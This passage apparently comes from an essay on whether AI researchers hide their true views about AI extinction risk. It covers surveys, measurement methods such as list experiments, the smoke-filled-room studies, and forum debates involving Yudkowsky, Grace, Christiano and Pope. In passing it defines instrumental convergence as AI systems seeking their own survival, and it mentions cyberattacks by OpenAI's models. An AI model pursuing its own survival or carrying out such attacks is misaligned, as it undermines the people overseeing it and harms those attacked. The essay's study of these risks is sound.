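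If those messages are typical, the workers in that chat were hiding their views from the public but not from one another. They knew what the others thought, so this was not pluralistic ignorance. The messages may not be typical, however. The people in the group chat chose to join it, the newspaper quoted only two messages, and people tend to write things like "we've all" when they are excited.

A difference between what someone says in private and what they tell the press doesn't by itself show which is closer to what they believe, because friends exert pressure too. Coxon assumed that the private version was the sincere one, which is natural because a press interview carries more obvious risks.

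Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, then backed Coxon in public and kept his job. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reported that he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned. A lab employee can evidently say this in public and give a figure. But his horizon was about six years longer than Coxon's, so he didn't confirm that people at Anthropic expect a possible catastrophe by 2030. He also spoke after Coxon, so his example doesn't show how freely a researcher could have spoken before then.

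### Surveys and anonymous interviews

Letters and chats come from people who chose to speak up. Surveys can in principle reach the others, and several organisations have tried.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, used the most direct test of pluralistic ignorance in its 2024 survey of alignment researchers. It asked respondents for their own views and then for their guesses about the community's. If 60 per cent of respondents doubt a view but guess on average that only 25 per cent of the community doubts it, they have misread one another, as the Princeton students did.

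A gap between respondents' guesses about their field and the survey result can mislead, because the guesses are about the whole field and the result covers only those who answered. Suppose 120 of a field's 400 researchers doubt the prevailing view. Half of the doubters fill in the survey, because they welcome the chance to give their opinion, but only a quarter of the other 280 do. Doubters then make up 60 of the 130 respondents, or 46 per cent. If every respondent guesses that 30 per cent of the field are doubters, they are all correct, but their guesses appear to be 16 points too low.

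People can also misjudge one another's views even when nobody is hiding anything. A few prolific writers may shape everyone's idea of what the community believes while the rest are busy running experiments. Accurate guesses wouldn't rule out self-censorship either, since everyone in the Anthropic group chat seems to have known what the others thought. The design measures how well people know their colleagues' opinions, and separate questions would be needed to find out why they guess wrong.

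The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, is surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI asks what concerns they are aware of, what stops them speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they could use to raise them. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, and AIWI plans to publish a report on the answers.

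To encourage honest answers, AIWI makes every question optional, including which company a respondent works for, and promises not to rank companies. The promise removes one reason for respondents to protect their employer by giving overly positive answers, but it could also make it harder to learn whether silence is worse at some companies than at others. AIWI also recruits through known routes and includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, to keep out impostors.

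AIWI's survey page, however, is inconsistent about metadata. The top promises "no metadata collection", but the FAQ further down mentions monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different data, but the most anxious employees are the most likely to read the small print and close the page. AIWI also advises people to use a personal device on a private network, which is sensible but reminds respondents of the danger just before they answer questions about it.

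The people who respond are probably interested in whistleblowing, so the share who report barriers will tend to be higher than in the workforce as a whole. AIWI's subject also differs somewhat from researchers' views of AI risk. A safety researcher who has seen her company skip a test and doesn't know whom to tell is hiding a fact about the company, but she may be open about her p(doom).

For its four-minute "Prestige Tax" survey of April 2026, the Institute for Classical Dialogue, an independent organisation that studies how research teams can reason better, invited junior researchers, interns and others with less than five years at a safety organisation to take part. It named METR and Redwood Research among the organisations it hoped to reach. The institute's hypothesis is that people low in a hierarchy keep quiet because they don't want to look naive or wrong, especially in front of someone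 whose papers they studied at university. If so, safety organisations would miss criticisms and odd ideas that turn out to be correct.

It is quite plausible that junior researchers withhold criticism because of their rank, but the survey would struggle to test this. The invitation explained the hypothesis before anyone answered, described silence as a systemic failure and said that telling staff "our doors are always open" is largely ineffective. A junior researcher who reads this and then reports that she holds back may partly be agreeing with the invitation. The institute also left out senior staff, so the survey could not show whether juniors withhold criticism more often than their bosses, as they would if rank were the cause. Bosses have their own reasons for keeping quiet, such as not wanting to crush a junior colleague's project.

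Anonymous interviews cover fewer people than surveys but give more detail. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, has published series of them. An interviewee can explain what she wouldn't say under her own name and whom she has in mind when she holds back, which tick-box questions can't capture.

But editors choose whom to interview and which answers to print, and they are more likely to print a striking confession than "I say what I think". Anonymity also prevents readers from comparing what researchers say in interviews with what they say publicly. If an unnamed researcher gives a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, readers can't look up what he told a newspaper. The interviewer knows who each researcher is, so she could compare the interviews with their public statements and publish only the average difference. With 30 or 40 interviews, that average would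 be better evidence about self-censorship than any number of anonymous quotations.

### Ways to measure self-censorship

An ordinary anonymous poll records what people say when they feel relatively safe. To show that they say something else in public, a researcher needs a second measurement, and the best way to get one is to assign people at random to answer publicly or anonymously. Half of a group of alignment researchers would give a p(doom) knowing that it would appear under their names, and the other half would answer anonymously. Because the assignment is random, any large difference in the averages must come from the audience. Sowden and colleagues similarly compared spoken and typed answers about shades of grey, but the same people gave both.

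The field is small and researchers' p(doom)s vary widely, so averages are noisy. If answers typically lie about 25 percentage points from the mean, splitting 100 researchers into two halves would give a difference with a margin of error of about 10 points. With 400 researchers, it would be about 5. A large effect would show up, but a habit of understating p(doom) by five points in public might not. Some people would also refuse to answer under their own names, and those who refuse may have the most to hide.

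Some respondents won't trust a promise of anonymity, but a list experiment never requires them to reveal their answer. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have lived in more than two countries", and each person reports only how many are true of them. A second group sees the same four and a fifth, perhaps "I think AI is more dangerous than I admit at work". If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second's is 2.35, about 35 per cent of the second group must hold the sensitive view, but nobody can tell who, except when a person reports that all five are true. The harmless statements therefore need to be ones that are rarely all true of the same person.

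If a list experiment suggests that 35 per cent of a group hold a view, but only 20 per cent of a comparable group admit to it when asked directly, the 15-point difference estimates how many conceal it. The harmless statements on the lists add a lot of noise to this estimate. With 1,000 people split evenly between the two lists, and counts that vary by about 1 from person to person, the true figure could be between about 2 and 28 points. Narrowing the margin on the list's own estimate to 5 points would take more than 6,000 people. A list experiment could work across the whole staff of the big labs, but for alignment researchers alone it would give only a rough estimate.

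Randomised response offers similar protection with less noise. Each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60 per cent of people say "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share of "yes" answers is about 20 per cent. With 1,000 people, the margin of error on that estimate is about 6 points. The method depends on people following an odd instruction, and someone who dreads being thought an alarmist may say "no" even when the coin lands heads.

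Neither AIWI nor the Institute for Classical Dialogue describes using either technique. AIWI polls people directly and anonymously. In AE Studio's survey, respondents also guessed about other people. Studies that randomly assign audiences have so far had students judge lines and shades of grey.

Before-and-after comparisons need no survey because they use statements people have already made, but the obvious ones are hard to interpret. In July, Amodei signed a letter that did not ask anyone to slow down. On 12 September he published an essay saying that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He may have thought so all along and felt able to say it because Coxon had resigned days before. He may also have changed his mind for the reasons he gave for his growing concern, which were the prospect of AI improving itself and recent cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. Either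 would be a good reason.

A better comparison would include people who saw the same news but experienced no change in social pressure. For example, a researcher could compare changes in the public statements of people who left a lab with changes in their former colleagues' statements over the same months. People who leave labs are unusual, which weakens the result, but the Hugging Face break-in would at least have affected both groups.

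The July letter may allow a cleaner test. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it publicly, so their employees who signed afterwards knew that their employer approved. If people signed anonymously because they feared their employer, the anonymous share among later signatories should have dropped at Anthropic and OpenAI, with no similar drop at Google. If they were worried about strangers on the internet, the endorsements should have made little difference. Late signatories may be more timid than early ones, but that should be true at all three companies. The organisers presumably know when each person signed, and anyone who saved dated copies of the list could do a rougher count.

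## The fear of seeming alarmist

A researcher fears seeming alarmist when she expects that voicing a serious risk will damage her reputation as a sober scientist. She may be quite sure of the risk. She could put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 per cent and still tell a colleague at a conference only that "there are some long-term questions". She is protecting her reputation, unlike someone who understates a risk to officials to persuade them. Among people who are already worried, she may instead be embarrassed to give a low estimate, which can seem naive.

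Warning about an unlikely disaster is likely to hurt a researcher's reputation, even if her estimate of the risk is correct. Suppose she correctly puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent. If it happens, nobody will be left to credit her, and in the other 90 per cent of cases she will look like someone who panicked.

### The smoke-filled room

People usually cite an experiment from Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) for this fear. They asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, let smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Some students sat alone, some sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires, and some sat with two other students who knew as little as they did.

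According to Macmillan's social psychology textbook, 75 per cent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent of those who sat with passive actors did. When three real students sat together, somebody reported it in three of the eight groups. Only one of these groups had done so within four minutes, according to a textbook chapter from CNM, a college in New Mexico.

Comparing 38 per cent with 75 understates the effect of being in a group, because only one of a group's three members had to report the smoke. If each member had been as likely to report it as a student alone, 98 per cent of groups would have done so. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be luck.

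CNM's chapter explains the result as pluralistic ignorance. Each student was unsure what the smoke meant and looked to the others, who were just as unsure and doing the same. Nobody seemed worried, so each concluded that the others knew it was harmless. This explanation needs only informational influence, since the students could have made this mistake without caring how they appeared to the others.

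In another experiment from 1968, Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, and then one speaker, played by an actor, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear. Embarrassment is a poor explanation, because the other listeners couldn't see them. The students who didn't go for help may have assumed that somebody else would. An AI researcher might likewise stay quiet because more famous people are already giving the warning.

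The presence of other people has less effect on whether someone helps when the need is unambiguous, according to a 2011 meta-analysis of 105 studies by Fischer and colleagues, cited in CNM. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in. The danger from future AI is very ambiguous, so the smoke-filled room is a fair comparison, but the inhibition should weaken as the evidence gets clearer.

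### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, used the experiment to argue against postponing work on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) until it was close. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Yudkowsky noted that most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people walk out for an alarm and hesitate over smoke. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they would hesitate more over the alarm.

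He concluded that people hesitate to react to smoke because they fear looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about whether there is a fire. A fire alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without losing face.

In his view, AI researchers were waiting for an event that would make concern respectable in the same way, and no such event would come. People can explain away any particular advance. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. He also thought people could not rely on experts to see AGI coming. For example, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it.

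Yudkowsky had little evidence that researchers were acting sober to please an audience. At one conference, most of a panel of famous AI scientists agreed that AGI was very far away, while two others on the panel kept quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. He inferred that the panelists who had sounded confident earlier wanted applause and had not made a forecast. He may be right, but they may also have hesitated because a stranger had asked them a hard question in public.

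Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave an aggregate forecast of 44 years, while those asked when all occupations could be automated gave one of 121 years. Yudkowsky thought the forecasts differed because the researchers had no real estimate and gave whatever answer sounded right. A commenter on the essay suggested that the second group may have felt bound to give a later date for "all occupations" because they had first dated the automation of several particular jobs, each harder than the last.

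### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that surveys machine-learning researchers about the future of AI, thought about half of this was right. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) split Yudkowsky's account of fires into premises. In his account, people dislike looking scared, so they react less to an ambiguous danger when others are watching. They also treat one another's calm as evidence, so each person's restraint encourages the next person's. An alarm then frees them to act by making it common knowledge that they may. Grace tentatively accepted everything except the part about alarms, but later questioned the rest too.

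Grace pointed out that people often don't leave when a fire alarm rings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left quickly once someone in a vest told them to. Grace thought that alarms mostly work by waking people who have not noticed the fire, by making an unbearable noise, or because a school or employer has ordered everyone to obey them. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides her own feelings. Evidence about AI can gradually do the same. In 2021 a worried researcher could already point to GPT-3, a language model that had startled people, instead of saying that AI seemed scary to her.

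Grace also disputed the premise that people don't act without an alarm. Worry about the ozone layer began with small groups who investigated it. A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences strongly supported their hypothesis, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, also spread from a few people, although other scientists never stopped opposing them.

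Grace suggested that concern in these cases develops as it usually does when a group smells smoke. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and says, a little less casually, that it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each person tests how much worry the others will accept, and the level of concern rises or falls from there. Embarrassment interferes with this process. Grace was once standing in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard an enormous bang. They joked about it and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and secretly looked it up on her phone. But in her account embarrassment only slows the process, and anyone who speaks early makes it easier for the next person to speak, much as in Granovetter's threshold model.

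People who worry about a risk may eventually form a group of their own, whose approval matters more to them than mockery from outside. This describes the AI safety community well, although a remark that is safe to make among friends there might still hurt a researcher's reputation at a machine-learning conference.

Finally, Grace questioned whether fear of embarrassment explains the smoke experiment at all. Three people have more information than one, so the groups might have been right to react less, and people alone might overreact. The students who stayed in their seats told Latané and Darley that they had decided there wasn't a fire, and explained the smoke as steam, smog or even a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. None said they had been afraid of looking silly, though they may have been fooling themselves, as Yudkowsky would expect. Grace also noticed that she would find it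 about as hard to wear a cape in public, or to leave a room because money seemed to be falling from the sky outside, as to react to the smoke, though neither would make her look frightened.

People may hate to stand out, or they may worry that leaving first looks like a bid to lead, which is humiliating if nobody follows. Grace proposed a thought experiment to tell such explanations apart. Suppose the person leaving says, "I'm just going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious." He has admitted to fear but hasn't asked anybody to follow him. If fear were the shameful part, saying this should make leaving harder, but her intuition was that it makes leaving easier. She came to think the pressures against showing fear were somewhat stronger overall than the pressures in favour, with many exceptions.

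If researchers mainly fear looking frightened, their public statements will make the field seem calmer than it is. But they may mainly fear standing out from their colleagues. In that case, a calm researcher on a frightened team has as much reason to keep quiet as a frightened one on a calm team, so public statements could make the field seem either calmer or more frightened than it is. Grace's arguments make this second possibility at least as plausible as the first.

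### Concern and silence among machine-learning researchers

The fear of seeming alarmist ought to be strongest among machine-learning researchers, most of whom do not work on safety or mix much with people who do. In 2021, when few of them talked publicly about extinction, Grace reported that the median respondent to a large survey she had helped to run put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction, at about 5 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 per cent of respondents in a later round put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent.

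The surveys recorded only probability estimates, so they don't show why hardly anyone mentions the risk in a field whose typical member sees a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The field looks like a room full of people ignoring smoke, but there are other explanations for the silence.

One possible reason researchers don't express concern about AI risk is that many have barely thought about it. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the 1,090 people emailed. Of these 111, 63 per cent had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. People who have never considered a risk aren't hiding an opinion about it, although stigma could be part of why they never read about it.

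Another explanation is that researchers sincerely dislike alarmism. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A scientist who holds both views will take care not to sound like the people she thinks exaggerate, and she will still be saying what she believes.

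In March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, talking through the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. According to Field's summary, machine-learning researchers preferred material written by other machine-learning researchers, with more technical content and less philosophy. One would expect this preference if the arguments had a bad reputation because of who was making them, but one would also expect it of specialists in nearly any subject.

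### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

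The statement came about as close to Yudkowsky's fire alarm as anything could. The signatories' names were public, so a researcher who used the word "extinction" the following week knew that her colleagues had probably seen them too. She could also cite two of the most eminent people in her field instead of her own judgement. Grace had expected an alarm to take this form, if one came. She had written that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than any technical advance was, because somebody else had taken responsibility for the judgement.

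It is harder to say how much the statement changed. ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, so researchers had new evidence as well as new permission to speak, and nobody seems to have measured their willingness to do so before and after. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, though only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. Poll respondents risk nothing by agreeing, but the YouGov result suggests that a researcher who feared ridicule had more to fear from her colleagues than from voters.

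The signatories' companies also went on building more capable models. This seems similar to the rerun Grace described, in which the alarm rang and the person in the room stayed seated. Embarrassment can't have been the only thing keeping the signatories from stopping, since they had overcome it by signing publicly. They had commercial reasons to continue, and some thought a more careless rival would otherwise build such models first.

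### Where the stigma is now

Extinction remains a minority concern among AI researchers in general. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 4,260 of them what one thing worried them most. About 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment and control, while 5 per cent named hype. One respondent, who was worried about how people would use AI, added, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". This respondent evidently wanted to avoid being misunderstood, perhaps in an embarrassing way.

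O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. They reasonably criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them for a probability of extinction, since people will supply a number for something they never otherwise think about. But their own question can miss concerns that researchers do have. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a near certainty of mass disinformation could reasonably name disinformation, and would then count as unconcerned about extinction. The two sets of results are compatible if many researchers think a catastrophe is possible but few think about it often. The answers also date from June and July 2024, well before the events of 2026.

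Those events have made it much easier for people at the frontier labs to talk about extinction. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) could still introduce a podcast by saying that people had collectively moved on from the subject since 2023. By September, Evan Hubinger was giving his probability that AI would kill everyone under his own name, while working at Anthropic. Yudkowsky had predicted that it would never be clear, before the end, that people could call AGI imminent without looking stupid. More than a thousand lab employees wrote in July that their companies might be close to automating AI research, which counts against the strong form of that prediction. But he allowed that the signs might become blatant very late, so he could reply that we have reached that point.

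Some of the stigma may have moved from naming the danger to asking for a halt. The 2023 statement asked for no particular policy, and the July 2026 letter did not ask anyone to slow down. Field's survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom thought AGI should be built "eventually, but not soon". Slowing down also became easier to advocate after Dario Amodei called for it in September. An outright halt, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want, has far fewer open supporters among lab staff. Other staff may be hiding their support, or they may just disagree, as might be expected of people who chose to work at a lab.

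The word "doomer" could bring back some of the old stigma. Field listed it with "accelerationist" in 2025 as a sign that the debate was turning tribal, and Mark Zuckerberg's complaint about his rivals' "doom" was similar in tone. When politicians or executives use such a label, they turn a claim about risk into a sign of which side the speaker is on. Neither Field nor O'Donovan and colleagues report asking whether the label had made anyone keep quiet, so we can only guess at its effect. It probably does little to deter a committed safety researcher, whose friends are on the same side, and more to deter moderates, who already had reason to stay out of a polarised argument.

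## Pessimism and optimism as signs of status

Some circles use "doomer" as an insult, while in others a researcher has more to lose by seeming relaxed about AI risk. According to the status hypothesis, people shade their views towards the p(doom) their own circle respects. Status here means a person's standing in that circle, which affects whether others listen to her, cite her and invite her to things. Under this hypothesis, a high p(doom) marks a person as serious and well read in parts of the rationalist and effective-altruist communities, while in parts of academic machine learning and the labs, a low one marks her as technically competent.

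The hypothesis is that listeners admire people for expressing pessimism or optimism, and that speakers adjust what they say to win that admiration. Either part could be true alone. Members of a forum might admire pessimists and still say exactly what they think. They might also all be pessimists without admiring one another for it, so a high average p(doom) is not evidence of status-seeking. A researcher who thinks the chance of doom is somewhere between 10 and 40 per cent can say "40" to one audience and "10" to another and feel honest both times.

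### When a p(doom) works as a signal

Stating a probability can raise someone's standing only if people whose opinion matters to her hear it and take it as evidence of something they can't easily check. On a forum, they usually take it as evidence of whether she has understood the arguments for AI risk.

Suppose half of a forum's newcomers have read those arguments. Of those who have, 60 per cent give a p(doom) above 20 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of those who haven't. A member who sees a newcomer give a high number can be 75 per cent confident that she has done the reading, but only 33 per cent confident if she gives a low one. A newcomer who has read all the arguments and thinks the probability is 5 per cent will therefore probably be taken for someone who hasn't read them, and she could avoid this by saying 25 per cent.

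Anyone can give a high number, such as 25 per cent, without having done the reading. If half of the ignorant newcomers who would have given a low number switch to a high one, 60 per cent of newcomers and 60 per cent of well-read members give high numbers, and readers can no longer use the number to tell the two groups apart. A signal lasts only if it is harder to fake than to send honestly. On a forum, faking becomes hard when others ask a member to defend her number, which is easy if she knows the literature and embarrassing if she doesn't. But a well-read optimist can defend 5 per cent just as knowledgeably. If she argues equally well and still gets less respect, the forum's members are rewarding the conclusion rather than the knowledge behind it.

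In a machine-learning department, colleagues may take a researcher's high p(doom) as a sign that she believes science fiction. But they can also judge her by reading her papers and running her code, so her p(doom) should matter less to them. Much alignment research is harder to check. One forum critic complained that, without machine learning's standards of rigour, personality and celebrity have too much influence on which alignment work people admire.

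Nate Soares of MIRI once openly inferred how much people knew about AI risk from how high they thought it was. He wrote that he didn't think "most anyone who's studied the issues" considered the danger really small. A commenter replied that, as far as they could recall, Quintin Pope, who had written long responses to Yudkowsky's arguments, had put his p(doom) at around 1 per cent. Another commenter had met educated sceptics with estimates that low. Soares answered that he had written "most anyone" to allow for exceptions. He may well be right about what most people who have studied the issues believe, but an informed optimist who reads his remark learns that people will assume she is uninformed until she proves otherwise.

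### The fear of seeming naive

A researcher may worry that a mild estimate of the risk or a basic question will make her look naive, as if she hasn't understood the problem. Yudkowsky has given optimists some reason to expect this. In a 2023 podcast interview, he suggested that researchers lose their optimism with experience, describing people who "have not run into the actual problems of alignment" and were waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics".

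Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, called the implication that he was optimistic only because he was inexperienced "pretty patronizing", but added that being annoying didn't make Yudkowsky wrong. His main reply was that cynics have a poor record in machine learning. Learning theorists had good reasons to expect very large neural networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new, but the networks worked anyway. He also cited research on the "cynical genius illusion", people's tendency to assume that cynics are cleverer than others. That research is about distrust of other people, so it is only suggestive about how people judge AI forecasts.

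Pope also turned the charge of inexperience against Yudkowsky. In an argument about how hard alignment would be, Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to produce images, were too finicky to have worked at the first attempt. In fact, their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, got them working with less than a day's effort. A machine-learning researcher would find that mistake about as telling as a forum member would find ignorance of the standard arguments for doom. Each side can read the other's p(doom) as a sign of ignorance, either of those arguments or of machine learning.

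Pope borrowed a partial explanation from the economist Robin Hanson. Small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own language, which sceptical outsiders rarely bother to learn. The outsiders then make broad objections that the group finds shallow. A low p(doom) can therefore be a fairly accurate sign that someone hasn't read the arguments, even if the arguments are wrong.

### What each side accuses the other of

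Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had written about 120 posts on LessWrong, announced in *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* that he no longer wanted to be there. He wrote that the site and parts of the rationality community "don't meet my standards for discourse ...", but left most of the explanation for another time. He also criticised loose analogies in rationalist arguments about AI risk, such as comparing evolution to training a neural network, and offered $50 to anyone who caught him using an unsupported analogy in his own recent posts. If readers forgive a weak analogy because it leads to a gloomy conclusion, a pessimist needs less evidence than an optimist to win their approval, though Turner didn't accuse anyone there of admiring pessimism for its own sake.

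Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, went further than Turner by writing of an "Optimist community" that included herself and Pope. One forum member begged her not to invent tribes where none existed. To show that the existing communities were not uniformly pessimistic, he listed estimates from well-known people in and around them. In 2019 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would be safe without any extra intervention. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent in 2022, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave about 33 per cent in 2023. Another member thought the objector was "playing dumb", arguing that the rationalist and effective-altruist communities were plainly pessimistic and that Belrose's label was a reaction to that.

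The list is good evidence against a crude version of the status hypothesis, because people evidently didn't need a p(doom) of 90 per cent to be admired. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, who can't rely on an established reputation when they disagree.

Belrose's own label might create the same problem in reverse. When someone defined optimism as giving too much weight to good outcomes, she replied that she and Pope meant the belief that alignment is easy, "along with a couple ethical/political values". If a low p(doom) comes with political values, other optimists will take it partly as a sign of loyalty. An optimist who came to think alignment was hard might then hesitate to say so.

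Pessimists answer that the stronger pressure is towards optimism. One pointed to people who enjoy building more capable systems, can get rich by doing it, and would rather not consider whether they are causing harm. The incentives on that side seemed ten times stronger to him, but he had no measurement, and much of the incentive he described is financial rather than social. Christiano, who is far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, made a complaint more about social pressure. He thought people tended to think of accidents that seemed "more realistic and less sci fi", even though these were much less likely to threaten humanity's survival and were sometimes less plausible too.

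Sceptics can also gain status by looking down on people who worry. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* is an outsider's attack that a LessWrong user shared approvingly. In the discussion, one commenter thought its rhetoric made it easy to stay on a "high horse". If AGI isn't near, the sceptic can dismiss other people's worry as "silly theater" without proposing anything. This fairly describes how detachment can look sophisticated, but it doesn't show that the sceptic was insincere.

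### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing MIRI's new "Death With Dignity" strategy. He argued that humanity was very likely doomed because alignment was extremely hard and nobody had a plausible plan. He proposed that people work to increase the log odds of survival and think of this as dying with more dignity. On a log-odds scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent counts for about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent.

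Readers upvoted the post heavily, but not all of them liked it. One said the votes made him feel he was "going crazy", because he thought the post would make nobody happier or more productive. Another said the post had brought him to tears. A third said it had finally convinced him to try to solve alignment, since he could no longer expect the experts to do it. A defiant comment rejecting the post's attitude was also popular, and at least one person loved both the post and the comment.

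It is hard to tell why readers upvoted the post. They might have liked Yudkowsky's conclusion, his candour or his prose, or thought it important news that the head of a research tradition had given up hope. The date also caused confusion, and a later comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, explained that the title and one answer were jokes and the rest was serious. The votes show that extreme pessimism from a famous writer could be very popular on the forum, but an unknown writer with the same p(doom) might have attracted little attention.

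The disagreement that followed was partly about morale. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted, for the sake of argument, that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. It objected that dying with dignity sounded "demotivating and depressing", and so might not help people do that. Granting an opponent's premises is a normal way to argue, but a newcomer who read only these two posts could easily have concluded that all serious people thought doom was very likely and disagreed only about how to cope with it.

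### Christiano's reply

Christiano disputed much more of the argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he responded to another of Yudkowsky's posts from that year, a list of reasons to expect disaster. He began with 19 points of agreement, including that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. In a longer list of disagreements, he called Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" and mostly ignorant of the state of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and described some of his reasoning as sloppy. He also thought that if Yudkowsky had been making concrete predictions for the past ten years, he would have lost many of them to people more like Christiano.

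Commenters on the forum received Christiano's reply warmly. Several said they agreed with him more than with Yudkowsky, and one was grateful to him for putting into words a vague sense that something was off. The reply was still the top post on his Alignment Forum profile in a March 2026 copy held by Longterm Wiki, though that may only be because he pinned it.

So the forum did not punish every challenge to its leading pessimist. But Christiano was unusually well placed to challenge him. Readers already respected Christiano, and he explained that he had opened with agreements partly to avoid seeming to argue that everything was fine. He was also not very optimistic. In the comments he put the risk of losing control of the future to AI at "more like 20% than 99.99%", and 20 per cent is about four times the median answer in the AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. A warm welcome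 for an unknown author who argued for 2 per cent would be much better evidence that the forum judged arguments on their merits.

One reader would have guessed that Christiano's risk estimate was anywhere between 30 and 90 per cent, and said they were relieved to learn it was 20. Christiano hadn't been hiding his opinion, but the reader had still misjudged it, perhaps because Yudkowsky's recent posts had been so prominent.

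A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment then mentioned that he had privately written his own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, which overlapped a lot with Christiano's. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked. He wondered whether people were afraid to express disagreement until Christiano did. He thought the same thing had happened among pessimists, and that this explained why the tone of the whole discussion had changed so fast after he became the first to say that everybody was going to die.

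The student answered with six reasons, in order of importance, and tried to give his true ones even if they made him look bad. Turning his notes into a post would have taken a lot of work. He had no name in the field and feared that people would treat his opinions as the "ramblings of a self-impressed newcomer", which mattered because he was about to look for a career in it. He expected someone more established to write a better reply. He was generally anxious about posting, and Yudkowsky's list had made him so angry that his reply might have sounded angry too. Lastly, he might ask Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture in a course he was going to teach, and he thought Yudkowsky would probably refuse someone he knew as the author of an angry list. He put this reason at perhaps 1 per cent of his hesitation and included it because he found it funny.

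This is the best single piece of evidence for the fear of seeming naive, because the student had written down his disagreement before he knew that anyone important shared it. But he listed laziness first among his reasons for not posting, and the fear made him keep quiet rather than claim a higher p(doom) than he had. A newcomer with a very pessimistic list might have been just as afraid of looking shallow. Without such a comparison, his story shows that low status discourages people from posting, but not whether being optimistic discourages them further.

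Some other commenters thought it did. One told Yudkowsky that his scorn for other people's ideas had taught nearly everyone except people like Christiano to "just shut up". Another said that a comment disagreeing with Yudkowsky had to be much better than one agreeing with him to get a hearing. A third disagreed, saying that LessWrong was fairly good at showing that it valued high-quality criticism and that most of the silence was due to the usual reasons people don't publish their thoughts. Somebody else opened a thread for half-baked ideas about AI safety, so that people could post ideas without claiming they were good. These are all anecdotes from people who were willing to comment.

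### Other reasons why people cluster

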